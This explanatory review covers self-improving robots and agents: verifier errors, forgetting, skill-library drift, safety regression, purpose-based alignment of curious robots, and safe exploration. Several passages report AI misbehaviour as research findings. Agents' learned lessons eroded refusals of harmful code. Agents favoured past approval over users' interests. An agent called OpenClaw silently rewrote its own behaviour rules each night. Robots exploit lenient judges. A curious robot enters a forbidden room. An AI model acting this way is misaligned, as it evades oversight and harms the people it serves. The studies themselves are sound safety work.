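|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts all half insertions | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 100% |
| Judge accepts 50% of them | 5% | 8% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Judge accepts all, robot keeps some demonstrations | 8% | 14% | 23% | 28% | 29% |

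In the first row, the robot's recorded success rate never falls, because the judge counts half insertions as successes. By round 10, only 35% of the recorded successes are real.

By the same formula, *x* settles at *fm*/(1 − *m* − *f*) if *f* is below 1 − *m*, and otherwise grows without limit. Here the judge only has to reject more than 10% of half insertions to stop them from taking over the training set completely. But if it rejects 20%, they still end up as 44% of the set. The model leaves out anything that would push the policy back towards full insertions, such as a reward for depth, so real robots may deteriorate more slowly or not at all.

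Researchers who study language and image models call the general problem *model collapse*. A model that trains on its own output for several generations tends to lose rare cases first and then resembles the original data less and less. Keeping the original human-made data in the training set limits the damage, as it does in the last row of the table.

Checking the answers does not prevent every problem. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) examined language models that train repeatedly on their own answers. Their first-try accuracy rose, but according to Lin's summary in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A robot could similarly become very good at inserting pins, but only from the direction that worked first.

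The choice of starting positions also filters the data. Han and colleagues note that a reset routine that restores only convenient states can supply a steady stream of attempts but leave out the failures the policy most needs to learn from. FIND offers some reassurance about short periods on real hardware, because its automatic judge's success count stayed close to the human count. But its practice runs lasted only hours, and the errors in the example take many rounds of retraining to dominate.

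### Forgetting old tasks

Training a policy only on data from its newest task can make it worse at older ones, even if the data are perfectly labelled. Training changes the same parameters that encode the older skills, and nothing in the new data shows that those skills have got worse. The clearest evidence of this comes from physical robots.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught a large pretrained policy five one-arm and five two-arm robot tasks, including stacking, pressing and folding clothes. People supplied 300 to 500 demonstrations per task, and the robot scored up to 100 points for how much of a task it completed. *Experience replay* means storing some old demonstrations and mixing them into later training.

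| Training method | Average score, one arm | Average score, two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One policy, one task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One policy, all tasks at once | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One policy, one task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

To separate forgetting from poor learning, write c(i,j) for the score on task i after training on tasks 1 to j, c̄(i) for the score of a policy trained on task i alone, and K for the number of tasks. Zhu and colleagues calculate

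$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\big[c(i,K)-c(i,i)\big], \qquad \text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=2}^{K}\big[c(i,i)-\bar c(i)\big]$$

Without replay, one arm averaged about 99 points on the first four tasks just after learning each one, but only 18 on them at the end, a backward transfer of −81. Storing 2% of the demonstrations for replay was enough to eliminate the average loss, and storing 0.2% reduced it to 9 points. The loss also depended on how often the old data appeared in training, and averaged 21 points when only 5% of training batches came from the store.

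Despite its title, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also found heavy forgetting in simulated robots that had no old data to replay. Their average success on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points. The resistance appeared when the robots replayed a small amount of old data. With 2% of the data stored, large pretrained policies lost 10 to 20 points, while smaller policies without pretraining lost 40 to 50. A few steps of retraining also restored skills that seemed lost, so some of the knowledge had survived in the network.

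The two studies agree that a robot should keep some old data, but they disagree about how far simulation can be trusted. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tasks are too similar to one another, and that the policies may have been pretrained on similar tasks. They also object that some studies scale the robot's movements using statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, which gives the policy information about later tasks. These are good reasons to expect more forgetting in a real workshop than in simulation.

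A more important disagreement is about robots that practise for themselves. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) argues that large policies can learn one task after another without serious forgetting when they train by reinforcement learning on their own attempts and adjust only a small part of the network. A plausible reason is that trial and error changes behaviour the policy already produces, whereas demonstrations may teach it quite different behaviour. That evidence comes from simulation. Zhu and colleagues tested real robots, but those robots learned only from human demonstrations, so the figures do not show how much a robot would forget when practising for itself.

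Engineers can also choose the old data more carefully. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) identifies the moments where an old task and a new one conflict inside the policy, and replays those first. This reduced forgetting in simulation and on a real robot, especially when little storage was available. The experiments used sequences of three to ten tasks, far fewer than a household robot would meet in a year.

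### Losing the ability to learn

A robot may keep its old skills and still become harder to teach. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity* and have measured it in neural networks that train for a long time on changing tasks. Han and colleagues warn that a policy that seems stable may have stopped adapting. Such a policy would still score well on a test that covers only old skills.

Zhu and colleagues found no sign of this over five tasks, since forward transfer was positive in every arrangement they report. It was +11.6 for one arm without replay. But nearly all of that gain must have come from the fourth task, because the other tasks had almost no room to improve or ended level with a separately trained policy. Five tasks are also a short test for a problem that builds up over a robot's long life.

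A model can also lose a skill that it never stops practising. Lin trained a language model on programming problems with a fixed, automatic test of each answer. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was one run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in shorter runs with several random starts and two model sizes. The collapse probably happens because continued training narrows the model around a few patterns that once earned reward. Penalising large changes to the model's internal numbers did not prevent it.

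Over ten consecutive training runs, stopping early and continuing from the best version raised the larger model's final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%. These were fairly small models learning to write code, so the figures are weak evidence about robots. But the pattern is a reason not to let a robot train overnight for a fixed number of steps and keep whatever version it ends with. The model's decline at least showed up in its own records, unlike that of a robot that learns to fool its judge.

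### Skill libraries that stop helping

A system can avoid overwriting its network by storing what it learns as text or code, as ASPIRE and PyRUA-REAL do. The library then has problems of its own. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, define drift in a skill library as the point at which an agent does worse with the library than it would with none:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{success rate}\mid \mathcal{S}_t] < \mathbb{E}[p_0]$$

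where 𝒮ₜ is the set of active skills in round t and p₀ is the success rate without skills. They describe a gradual process. Skills accumulate without anyone checking whether they work, near-duplicates make the right one harder to find, and outdated advice then causes failures that look like ordinary bad luck.

The experiment used 100 programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve reliably. Over 100 rounds, the model wrote skills based on its failures and decided whether to consult one for each new problem. The full system allowed up to 50 active skills and gave the model a guide to writing them. Once a skill had been used at least 100 times, the system retired it if its failures exceeded its successes by a tenth of its uses. On 40 problems kept for testing, the success rate rose from 25.8% to 58.4%, averaged over the last ten rounds. The table compares this gain with the gains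 from altered versions of the system.

| Version | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---|
| Full system | +32.8 |
| Up to 100 active skills | +31.7 |
| No guide to writing skills | +18.7 |
| Always consults the closest match | +7.7 |
| Writes skills but never uses them | +0.2 |
| Retires skills after as few as 20 uses | −1.9 |

The last row shows that a check meant to remove bad skills can do harm. That version retired a skill if it had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. A skill that works 60% of the time has about a 24% chance of failing that test over 20 independent uses. Under the full system's rule, the same skill has about a 0.2% chance of being retired at the first check. Retiring skills too hastily left only two active by the end, and they weren't the best ones.

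Zhang and colleagues always limited the number of skills, so their experiment doesn't directly show that unlimited growth is harmful. Doubling the limit barely changed the average gain but made the results much more variable. Other software studies provide some of the missing evidence. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that simple methods of finding the right skill can get worse once a library holds between tens and hundreds of skills. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added only two skills and marked down four.

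Limiting the library creates a different risk, that the robot will lose skills it still needs. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), the agent discarded its least-used skills when its library was full, and gradually lost skills for earlier kinds of problem. A robot's least-used skill might be the one for releasing a trapped hand, so frequency of use is a poor guide to which skills it can safely discard.

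Repeated editing can spoil a single skill too. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a rule for reading numbers from documents that the agent revised first to keep units, then to drop units that the question already gave, and then again for currency. Another skill, for spreadsheets, grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs that applied only to particular cells. Each edit fixed a real failure, as did each addition to the 3,000-line shelf finder in Wang's kitchen.

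The evidence on robot libraries is more encouraging so far. Agents succeeded at new tasks nearly twice as often with PyRUA-REAL's library as without it. But that library was still young, and the test does not show how it would perform with ten times as many skills.

### Losing safety habits along the way

An agent can get better at its work and less safe from the same experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent summarize lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs and consult them later. The language model itself did not change. With the lessons, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The lessons were about getting software tasks done, and they probably made the agent treat a harmful request as just another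 task.

Training on self-generated tasks had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned by inventing and solving programming problems, and all of them had become less safe. After its self-training, a computer-operating agent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites. This agent is their closest case to a robot, because it acted on what it saw instead of only writing text.

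Memories of past approval can also mislead an agent. In 40 hand-written cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a record of earlier actions and the ratings that followed. A customer-service agent, for example, could learn that refunds earn high ratings and start to offer them to people who hadn't asked. Leading models of 2025 followed the record at the expense of someone's real interests in more than 60% of cases. The cases were designed to elicit this behavior, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

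An agent allowed to edit its own instructions can make such changes permanent. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new rules to the file governing its behaviour. People noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is simple and plausible. Each night's rules influenced the agent's later behaviour, including how it edited the file the next night.

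These safety findings all come from software. A home robot with a similar memory might learn that fast work earns good ratings and gradually stop waiting for people to move out of its way. A test of its cleaning would miss this or even count it as progress. To catch it, someone would have to repeat the safety tests after every change to the robot's memory or instructions, not only after its policy is trained.

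### When the robot's body changes

A robot's behaviour can drift even if its policy, judge and library stay the same. If a camera mount slips by one degree, an object 60 centimetres away appears to shift by about 10 millimetres. The pin holes in ENPIRE's task are 4 millimetres wide, so a policy that relied on that camera alone would miss them.

Wear can also make a correct verifier wrong. Suppose it counts a pin as inserted when the gripper comes down to a certain height. Once the finger pads wear smooth, the pin slides 2 millimetres up into the grip during each insertion. The gripper still reaches the required height, but the pin is 2 millimetres short of full depth. The verifier accepts the attempt, and a robot that trains on accepted attempts learns from a false success. If it also learns to press harder to reach that height, the pads wear faster.

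Han and colleagues describe how a grasp setting or a reward threshold can become incorrect without any change to the software, but they don't report how fast this happens. The software equivalent is better documented. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies agent skills that fail because an outside service or program has changed. Its tool lists the conditions each skill depends on and checks only those. The tool raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. In cases where something relevant had changed, the best version found 76% of the problems.

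A robot could use the same approach. It could record the camera position, grip friction and pin length that a stored insertion skill assumes, then check them each morning with a reference pin in a test block. This would be harder than in software, where a version number can be looked up exactly, because friction has to be measured and varies from one grasp to the next.

The right repair depends on why a skill has failed. Han and colleagues distinguish skills that the robot has forgotten, skills that it still has but no longer selects, and skills that changed conditions have made invalid. The first kind calls for retraining, the second for a repair to the selection process, and the third for recalibration. Retraining a policy to compensate for a tilted camera may work for a while, but the policy will miss in the other direction once a technician straightens the mount. Restoring last month's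 software does not help if the robot's finger pads have worn away since then.

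## Can a robot choose its own goals and still serve people's purposes?

A robot with a well-calibrated camera, an accurate judge and a good memory can still spend months learning things that nobody wants. If intrinsic motivation sets its goals, it will practise whatever offers novelty or progress. In a house, it may become expert at spinning bottle caps, but it may also search a visitor's bag, break a vase or enter a forbidden room, since all of these are new to it. Gianluca Baldassarre, Richard Duro and colleagues call this the *autonomy-alignment problem*: how to let a robot direct its own learning while keeping that learning useful to people and consistent with wider values such as safety.

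Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose that people specify what the robot's learning is for and let the robot choose its particular goals. They call this the purpose framework. Giving the robot a fixed list of tasks would prevent it from choosing goals that don't serve people's purposes, but the reason for building such a robot is to cope with situations its designers did not foresee.

### Purposes, desires and goals

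The framework has three levels. A *purpose* is what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, described without reference to any particular place. A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of an objective. Some desires are *needs*, which the designer builds in. Keeping the battery charged is a need, and curiosity can be one. Other desires are *missions*, which the robot acquires while it is in use, mostly from what people ask of it. It may also generate missions that support the ones it has, such as learning to open the cupboard where the containers are. A *goal* is the set of situations in one particular place that would satisfy a purpose or a desire. The latest version of the framework calls desires "robot purposes" but still divides them into needs and missions.

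One example of a purpose is "fruit sorted by kind, each kind in its own container". The first kitchen has two apples, two pears and two containers. Each piece of fruit can be in either container or on the counter, which makes 81 possible arrangements. Two of them satisfy the purpose, one with the apples in the left container and the pears in the right, and one with the apples in the right container and the pears in the left.

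The second kitchen has two bananas, two lemons, a tomato and three bowls. Suppose the owner considers the tomato a vegetable and wants it left on the counter. Six arrangements then satisfy the owner, because the bananas can go in any of the three bowls and the lemons in either of the other two. If the robot's idea of fruit includes tomatoes, six arrangements also satisfy its mission, but each puts the tomato in its own bowl. No arrangement satisfies both the owner and the mission, although the robot and the owner agreed completely in the first kitchen.

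The framework's definition of alignment captures this difference. Let s be a state of the kitchen, h(s) the person's description of it and c(s) the robot's. Let u be the utility that each attaches to a description, positive for something wanted and negative for something to avoid. Leaving out noise in perception, the states that matter to each are

$$G_h=\{s : u_h(h(s))\neq 0\}, \qquad G_c=\{s : u_c(c(s))\neq 0\}$$

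and the robot's desire is aligned with the person's purpose in that kitchen when the two sets coincide. The definition covers perception as well as understanding. A robot whose camera cannot distinguish a lime from a small green apple will pick out the wrong states however well it has understood the request.

Matching sets would not be enough if the robot valued what the person wanted to avoid. A mission therefore takes its utilities from the purpose as well:

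$$u_c(e) = u_h(f(e))$$

where e is one of the robot's descriptions and f translates it into the person's terms. Most of the difficulty lies in getting f right.

### From purpose to desire, and from desire to goal

The framework describes three ways to match a desire to a purpose. A designer can build the desire in, but has to guess correctly what people will want. A person can state the purpose in ordinary language, which the robot also uses, but the two may attach different meanings to the same words. Or the robot can infer the purpose from examples that people show it, or that it discovers and a person approves. Examples avoid ambiguous words, but they take up the person's time, and a finite number of them may not reveal the general rule. For example, seeing apples and pears sorted, however many times, would not show the robot what to do with a tomato.

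It also matters how much of the purpose the person wants the robot to master. Someone who just wants tidy fruit is satisfied if the robot can reliably produce one acceptable arrangement. Someone who intends to ask for particular arrangements later needs it to be able to produce all of them. For the second case, the framework maximises the robot's average competence over the goal:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \frac{\int_{G} R_\theta(o)\,do}{\int_{G} do}$$

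Here G is the set of observations that count as achieving the goal, and R is the probability that a robot with policy parameters θ produces observation o on request. If the arrangements fall into ten equally large groups, a robot that can reliably produce every arrangement in one group but none in the others scores 0.1, though it would fully satisfy the first kind of user. Unlike the objective in REAL-X, this average covers only tasks within the purpose.

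The robot then has to ground the desire in its current surroundings. It identifies the objects present, works out which ones the desire concerns, and generates arrangements that would satisfy it. Grounding can fail even when the desire is right. For example, a robot might put the tomato in a bowl because it mistakes the tomato for an apple, in which case it needs better vision. If it does so because it counts tomatoes as fruit, its mission needs correcting instead. The robot then still has to learn the movements that reach a goal state, and it can give itself a reward of 1 whenever it reaches one.

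### When curiosity outbids a mission

A robot usually has several desires at once, so something has to arbitrate between them. The framework gives each desire i a priority πᵢ, which is separate from its current utility Uᵢ. When two desires conflict, the robot can choose between them with probabilities

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta\pi_i U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\pi_j U_j}}$$

where a larger β makes it follow the higher score more strictly. Suppose that tidying toys has priority 5 and curiosity has priority 2. When only a few toys are left on the floor, tidying has a utility of 0.3 and a score of 1.5. An unopened cupboard has a utility of 1 for curiosity and a score of 2. With β = 1 the robot explores the cupboard 62% of the time, and with β = 5 it does so 92% of the time, although tidying has the higher priority.

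When one action affects several desires, the framework adds up their weighted utilities. Suppose entering the study has a utility of −1 with priority 5, because the owner has forbidden it, and curiosity has priority 6 and a utility of 1/√N on the Nth visit. The first visit scores 6 − 5 = +1, compared with 0 for staying outside, so the robot goes in. The second visit would score 4.2 − 5 = −0.8, so it never goes back. A log of its behaviour over a year would look almost perfect, even though the robot could have broken a vase on that one visit.

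Strong enough curiosity can outweigh any finite penalty. The framework's alternative is a strict hierarchy in which the robot must satisfy safety needs before considering anything else. This works for a rule with a clear boundary, such as a closed door, but less well for "avoid any risk of breakage", which a robot could satisfy completely by never moving.

In the framework's thought experiment on arbitration, a user gives a robot the mission of visiting people by day, with priority 10, while its built-in need to recharge has priority 2. The robot keeps visiting people, risks running out of power, and disturbs someone asleep at night. The user then cuts the mission's priority to 5 and gives visits at night a negative utility. The robot now recharges when it needs to and no longer disturbs people who are asleep.

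Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) write in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose* that a designer often cannot find the best weights for a robot's drives, and that fixed weights may stop being suitable when the task changes. Their two-armed Baxter robot assembled parts under three drives: finishing the assembly, getting an approving gesture from a supervisor, and having enough light for its cameras. All the weights started at 0.5. Every 500 time steps, the system either kept its weights or tried new ones, which it adopted if they did better. Halfway through the 20,000 steps, the task changed to include showing each part to the supervisor, and the robot adapted its weights to match.

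Romero and colleagues conclude that whether the robot worked properly depended on the order of the weights, not their absolute size. But the Baxter's drives were either satisfied or not. When utilities are graded, as with a battery that empties gradually, the size of the weights matters too. With recharging weighted at 2 and visiting at 10, the robot recharges only when the utility of recharging is more than five times that of a visit. Cutting the visiting priority to 5 keeps the order the same but lowers that threshold to two and a half times.

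Automatic balancing is convenient for drives such as assembly and lighting, but it would be a poor way to set the weight on staying out of the study, because lowering that weight could let the robot satisfy its other drives more often.

### Pointing curiosity at the right objects

Two published systems implement parts of the framework. The European project PILLAR-Robots funded the first and has used the software architecture that runs the second. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, PILLAR-Robots aimed to validate demonstrators at "technology readiness level 5", the stage at which a technology works in a realistic setting. The tests of these two systems were simpler than that.

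Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, address the problem of useless learning. They start from LEXA, an existing system that explores wherever several predictive models disagree, and then practises reaching images from its own experience. Their version adds a purpose in five steps:

1. A user says something like "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a speech recogniser turns it into text.
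2. A vision model lists the objects on the table and their positions.
3. A language model selects the objects that matter for the purpose.
4. The arm starts each attempt near one of them.
5. The robot earns extra reward for interacting with them.

The total reward during exploration is

$$r = r_{\text{disagreement}} + r_{\text{near}} + r_{\text{lift}}$$

with equal weights. The second term is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when the object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. In the framework's terms, the first term is a built-in curiosity need and the other two stand for the mission. As the predictive models improve, they disagree less and the first term shrinks, while the other two keep their full value. The balance should therefore move towards the mission as learning goes on.

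The group tested the system on a simulated arm surrounded by three cubes and two boxes. The 24 test goals covered arm postures, reaching, pushing, and putting a cube in a box. On goals that involved the relevant cube, the robots with a purpose did much better than robots using LEXA or the group's own reconstruction of ALAN, a later system whose code is not public. They also learned to put that cube in a box, which the other robots had not begun to learn. They did somewhat worse on goals that involved the other cube. This is expected when robots focus on one cube, but it is also a small example of how control can limit what a robot discovers.

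Cartoni and colleagues point out that nobody rewarded pushing or placing directly, so the robot learned more than the behaviour its bonuses rewarded. That is a fair reply to the worry that it would simply hover near the cube. But lifting an object is most of what is needed to put it in a box, and the group did not test a robot that received the same bonuses for every object, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right cube and how much from rewarding lifting at all. Each purpose condition had only three training runs, all in simulation, and picking out blue things is about the easiest judgement a language model could be given.

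The system also deals only with relevance. It directs the robot toward some objects but does not keep it away from others, so a vase beside the blue cube would be at more risk than before.

### From a request to a set of drives

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, focus on translating what a person says. Their system uses three language-model instances in sequence. The first discusses the request with the user until it is clear, the second divides the clarified purpose into missions, and the third writes a *drive* for each mission. A drive is a short piece of code whose output measures how far the situation is from satisfying the mission and falls to zero on success.

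*Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots*, by Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the system, in which the designers gave the robot an alignment need with its own drive. This need prompts the robot to start a dialogue about what the user means, just as a low battery would prompt it to look for its charger.

For the purpose "arrange apples by colour", once the user has specified red on the right and green on the left, the system produced these missions:

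| Mission | Weight | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | Horizontal distance from hand to apple, plus 1 if the gripper is empty |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the red apple's position |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | As for the red apple |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | max(0, x − 0.5), where x is the green apple's position |

The weights rise to indicate the intended order. A person can read and check these drives. For instance, the second drive depends only on how far right the apple is, so an apple that has rolled off the right-hand edge of the table satisfies it just as well as one on the table.

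Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the dialogue on three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders by colour into baskets, and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote an ideal description of each purpose and scored how closely the system's final description matched its meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The users' first, vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, a picture of the intended result significantly improved the descriptions for two of the three purposes, but with dialogue the scores were high for all three whether or not there was a picture. Pictures mainly saved time, cutting the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3. Some conversations without pictures took 11 rounds.

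Dialogue helped so much because the instruction "sort the cylinders by colour" doesn't specify which basket each cylinder belongs in. In the ideal description, the red cylinder goes into the green basket and the blue cylinder into the yellow one. A language model couldn't infer that from general knowledge, so a person has to tell it.

The group then ran the whole system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently finished in three or four steps, close to the minimum. In the earlier simulated version, the robot already knew how to pick up the cylinder, place it and press the button, and had to learn only when to do each. The test shows that the generated drives can guide a robot through a short sequence, but the task left little room for misinterpretation.

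### Errors in translation

Each language model in the chain can add its own mistakes. After dialogue, the third model still produced invalid drives in 6 of 15 cases for the stacking task. In the earlier version, 84.1% of individual drives were valid on average. If errors were independent, a purpose that needs four drives would get a fully valid set only about half the time (0.841⁴ ≈ 0.50), but the errors probably cluster.

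Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues reply that the translation works well when the purpose is clear, and that most failures come from ambiguity the dialogue did not resolve. They attribute the stacking result to complexity, since a longer description leaves more room for ambiguity. The results in the earlier version do not fit this explanation well. There, stacking had the most reliable drives (94.3% valid) and sorting into baskets the least reliable (76.2%), whereas in the newer version sorting did very well and stacking did worst. The two versions may have used different models and standards, but it seems hard to predict which requests will go wrong.

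Their more useful reply is a way to detect the problem. When they translated a clear purpose several times, they got essentially the same valid drives each time, while ambiguous purposes often produced different sets. The system could therefore translate every purpose several times and ask the user for clarification whenever the results disagree. They have proposed this check but not yet tested it. It would catch requests that the model interprets inconsistently, but it would miss a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time, such as classing tomatoes as fruit when the user does not.

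The similarity score has a related weakness. Two descriptions that differ only in whether the red apple goes left or right would probably score as very similar, because they share nearly all their words and most of their meaning. The reward models in the drawer experiments had similar trouble distinguishing which drawer was open.

### Checking the match

The definition of alignment also provides no way to check whether it holds. The framework includes proofs of the conditions under which a desire and a purpose match, but these conditions concern the person's own descriptions and utilities, which nobody can observe directly. In a real kitchen, nobody can list either set of states.

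People can check only a sample of the arrangements that the robot counts as successes. If an owner looks at 30 chosen at random and approves them all, up to about 10% of such arrangements could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. The sample covers only that kitchen, and it can reveal arrangements that the robot wrongly accepts but not good ones that it never considers. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues acknowledge the effort that feedback requires and the difficulty of generalising from examples, and they present the framework as a way to divide the problem into manageable parts. It does that well, because an engineer who finds a tomato in a bowl can ask whether the mission, the vision or the priorities were at fault, which a single reward number would not reveal.

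The other objection is that a robot that asks questions has a person in the loop again. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues place the conversation before the robot begins to practise, when the user specifies the purpose. An ordinary user answers about three questions, instead of a programmer writing the drives by hand. This takes much less work than supervising attempts, because the work grows with the number of purposes rather than the hours of practice.

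But the dialogue can clarify only what the user thought to ask for. Someone who asks for sorted fruit is unlikely to mention the visitor's bag, the vase or the study, and the robot has no obvious reason to bring them up. In the framework's scenario, the user forbade visits at night only after seeing the robot disturb someone who was sleeping. Correcting the mission afterwards is good enough when the harm is a lost hour of sleep, but to protect things that can break, the robot needs physical constraints that apply before anyone has thought of the rule.

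## How is a robot's exploration kept from doing damage?

A program learning a video game can lose a million times and restart after each loss, but a robot that breaks a vase or scalds someone can't undo the damage. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford think guardrails designed for chatbots are inadequate when actions carry momentum and have irreversible effects.

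Another problem with trial and error is that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, 2023). Infants have much the same problem when they put harmful things in their mouths, but they have parents nearby. The problem is worse for a curious robot than for one with an assigned task, because novelty rewards are highest for the objects it has least experience of. A person could supervise the robot, but Gu and colleagues consider this too labour-intensive for complex real-world jobs. Engineers therefore have to build in some knowledge of danger before practice starts, and the methods differ mainly in how much knowledge they need.

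### Limits on force, speed and space

The simplest method is a controller that blocks any command that would take the robot past a fixed limit on force, speed or position. It works from the first attempt, whatever the policy has learned. As long as the sensors and motors work, a position limit can keep an arm from reaching a window and breaking it. In ENPIRE, described by Xiao and colleagues, exceeding a limit of this kind counts as a failure and starts a reset.

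The limits protect much less inside the permitted region. A half-kilogram vase on a smooth shelf starts to slide at a push of about 2 newtons (with a friction coefficient of 0.4), and seating a graphics card takes far more force. A limit low enough to protect the vase would stop the robot from installing the card. An article from Penn Engineering gives the example of pouring hot water into a mug or onto a hand. These two actions can involve the same force and speed in almost the same place. Alexander Robey, first author on the research behind the article, says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks.

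### A budget for breakages

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the robot a second number to watch besides its reward. If J_R(θ) is the expected reward per attempt for a policy with parameters θ, and J_C(θ) is the expected number of breakages, training solves

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

where d is the limit that the designer sets. A limit of 0.01 sounds strict. At 500 attempts a day, it permits five breakages a day.

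Training also tends to produce a policy that uses the whole damage allowance. Suppose a robot can put away glasses carefully, succeeding 80% of the time and breaking a glass in 0.1% of attempts, or quickly, succeeding 95% of the time and breaking a glass in 3% of attempts. Under a limit of 0.01 broken glasses per attempt, the policy with the most successes uses the fast way on 31% of attempts and succeeds 84.7% of the time. At 500 attempts a day, it breaks an average of five glasses a day, while always using the careful way would break one every two days.

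The limit describes the policy that training should end with, and the robot may exceed it on the way there. A common method puts a price λ on each breakage and raises the price while breakages are too frequent:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

Here Ĵ_C is the breakage rate in the latest batch of attempts and η sets how fast the penalty changes. In the example, the fast way scores higher until the penalty for a breakage reaches about 5.2 successes. If the penalty starts at zero, η is 10 and each batch has 100 attempts, the robot takes 26 batches to reach that level and breaks about 78 glasses in the process. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the breakage rate close to the limit after every update, but it also has to estimate that rate from breakages.

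A much lower limit is hard to check. One breakage a year at 500 attempts a day means about 5.5 per million attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a policy is that safe, its developers would need roughly 550,000 attempts without a breakage, or three years of practice. A limit on an average is also unsuitable for hazards that must never happen, because it doesn't separate frequent minor damage from rare severe damage. If the designer rates an accident as a hundred times as bad as a broken glass, a 0.01% chance of the accident and a 1% chance of the broken glass both come to 0.01.

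### Filters that override unsafe actions

A filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action before the robot carries it out. Gu and colleagues describe three designs. *Action masking* removes unsafe actions from the list before the policy chooses. *Action replacement* lets the policy choose and substitutes a safe action, such as stopping, if the choice is unsafe. *Action projection* substitutes the nearest safe action:

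$$a' = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert$$

where a_π is the action the policy chose and A_safe(s) is the set of actions that are safe in state s. Projection disturbs the robot's practice least, because a reach that is slightly too fast becomes a slightly slower reach.

The difficulty is in computing the safe set. For an arm moving towards a glass, the filter can work out the highest speed from which the arm could still stop:

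$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2\,b\,x}$$

where b is the arm's braking rate and x the distance to the glass. If the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared and the glass is 25 centimetres away, the limit is 1 metre per second, and the filter cuts any faster command to that. With the correct b and x and an instant response, the arm never touches the glass. Now suppose the arm has picked up a heavy pan and can brake at only half that rate. From 1 metre per second it needs half a metre to stop, so it hits the glass at about 0.7 metres per second, and the filter will have approved every command.

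The guarantee covers only hazards that the model includes and describes correctly. A filter that treats the glass as an obstacle keeps the arm away from it, but lets the robot pour boiling water into it if the model omits heat. Gu and colleagues list the assumptions behind several methods of safe exploration. One needs an accurate model of the robot or a controller that follows commands perfectly. Another needs a baseline policy that is already safe, and its performance depends heavily on how good that policy is. A third checks actions against a model of the robot's surroundings, but permits unsafe ones if that model is wrong.

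Some systems learn the boundary of the safe set as they go. They start with actions that people know to be safe and predict the result of a slightly bolder one, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. For a harm measure h that must stay below h_max, the robot may try action a only if

$$\mu(a) + \kappa\,\sigma(a) \le h_{\max}$$

Here μ is the predicted harm, σ the uncertainty and κ the number of standard deviations kept as a safety margin. Suppose a robot is learning how hard it can squeeze a plastic cup that must not bend by more than 4 millimetres. The cup bends 1 millimetre at 2 newtons and 2 at 4 newtons, so the robot predicts 3 at 6 newtons, give or take 0.5, and goes ahead. The method works because the cup bends gradually. A wine glass hardly bends at all until it cracks, so the same measurements would not warn the robot that the glass was about to break.

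### How a filter can hide a worsening policy

A filter that works well can also hide the fact that the policy is becoming less safe. Suppose the policy chooses an unsafe action in 1% of its 500 daily attempts in January, and in 8% by June. If the filter catches them all, the accident log is empty in both months, although overrides have risen from 5 to 40 a day. If the filter catches 99%, accidents go from one every 20 days to one every two and a half. If somebody switches the filter off for maintenance, or its camera gets dirty, the robot will carry out about eight times as many unsafe actions in June as it would have after the same failure in January.

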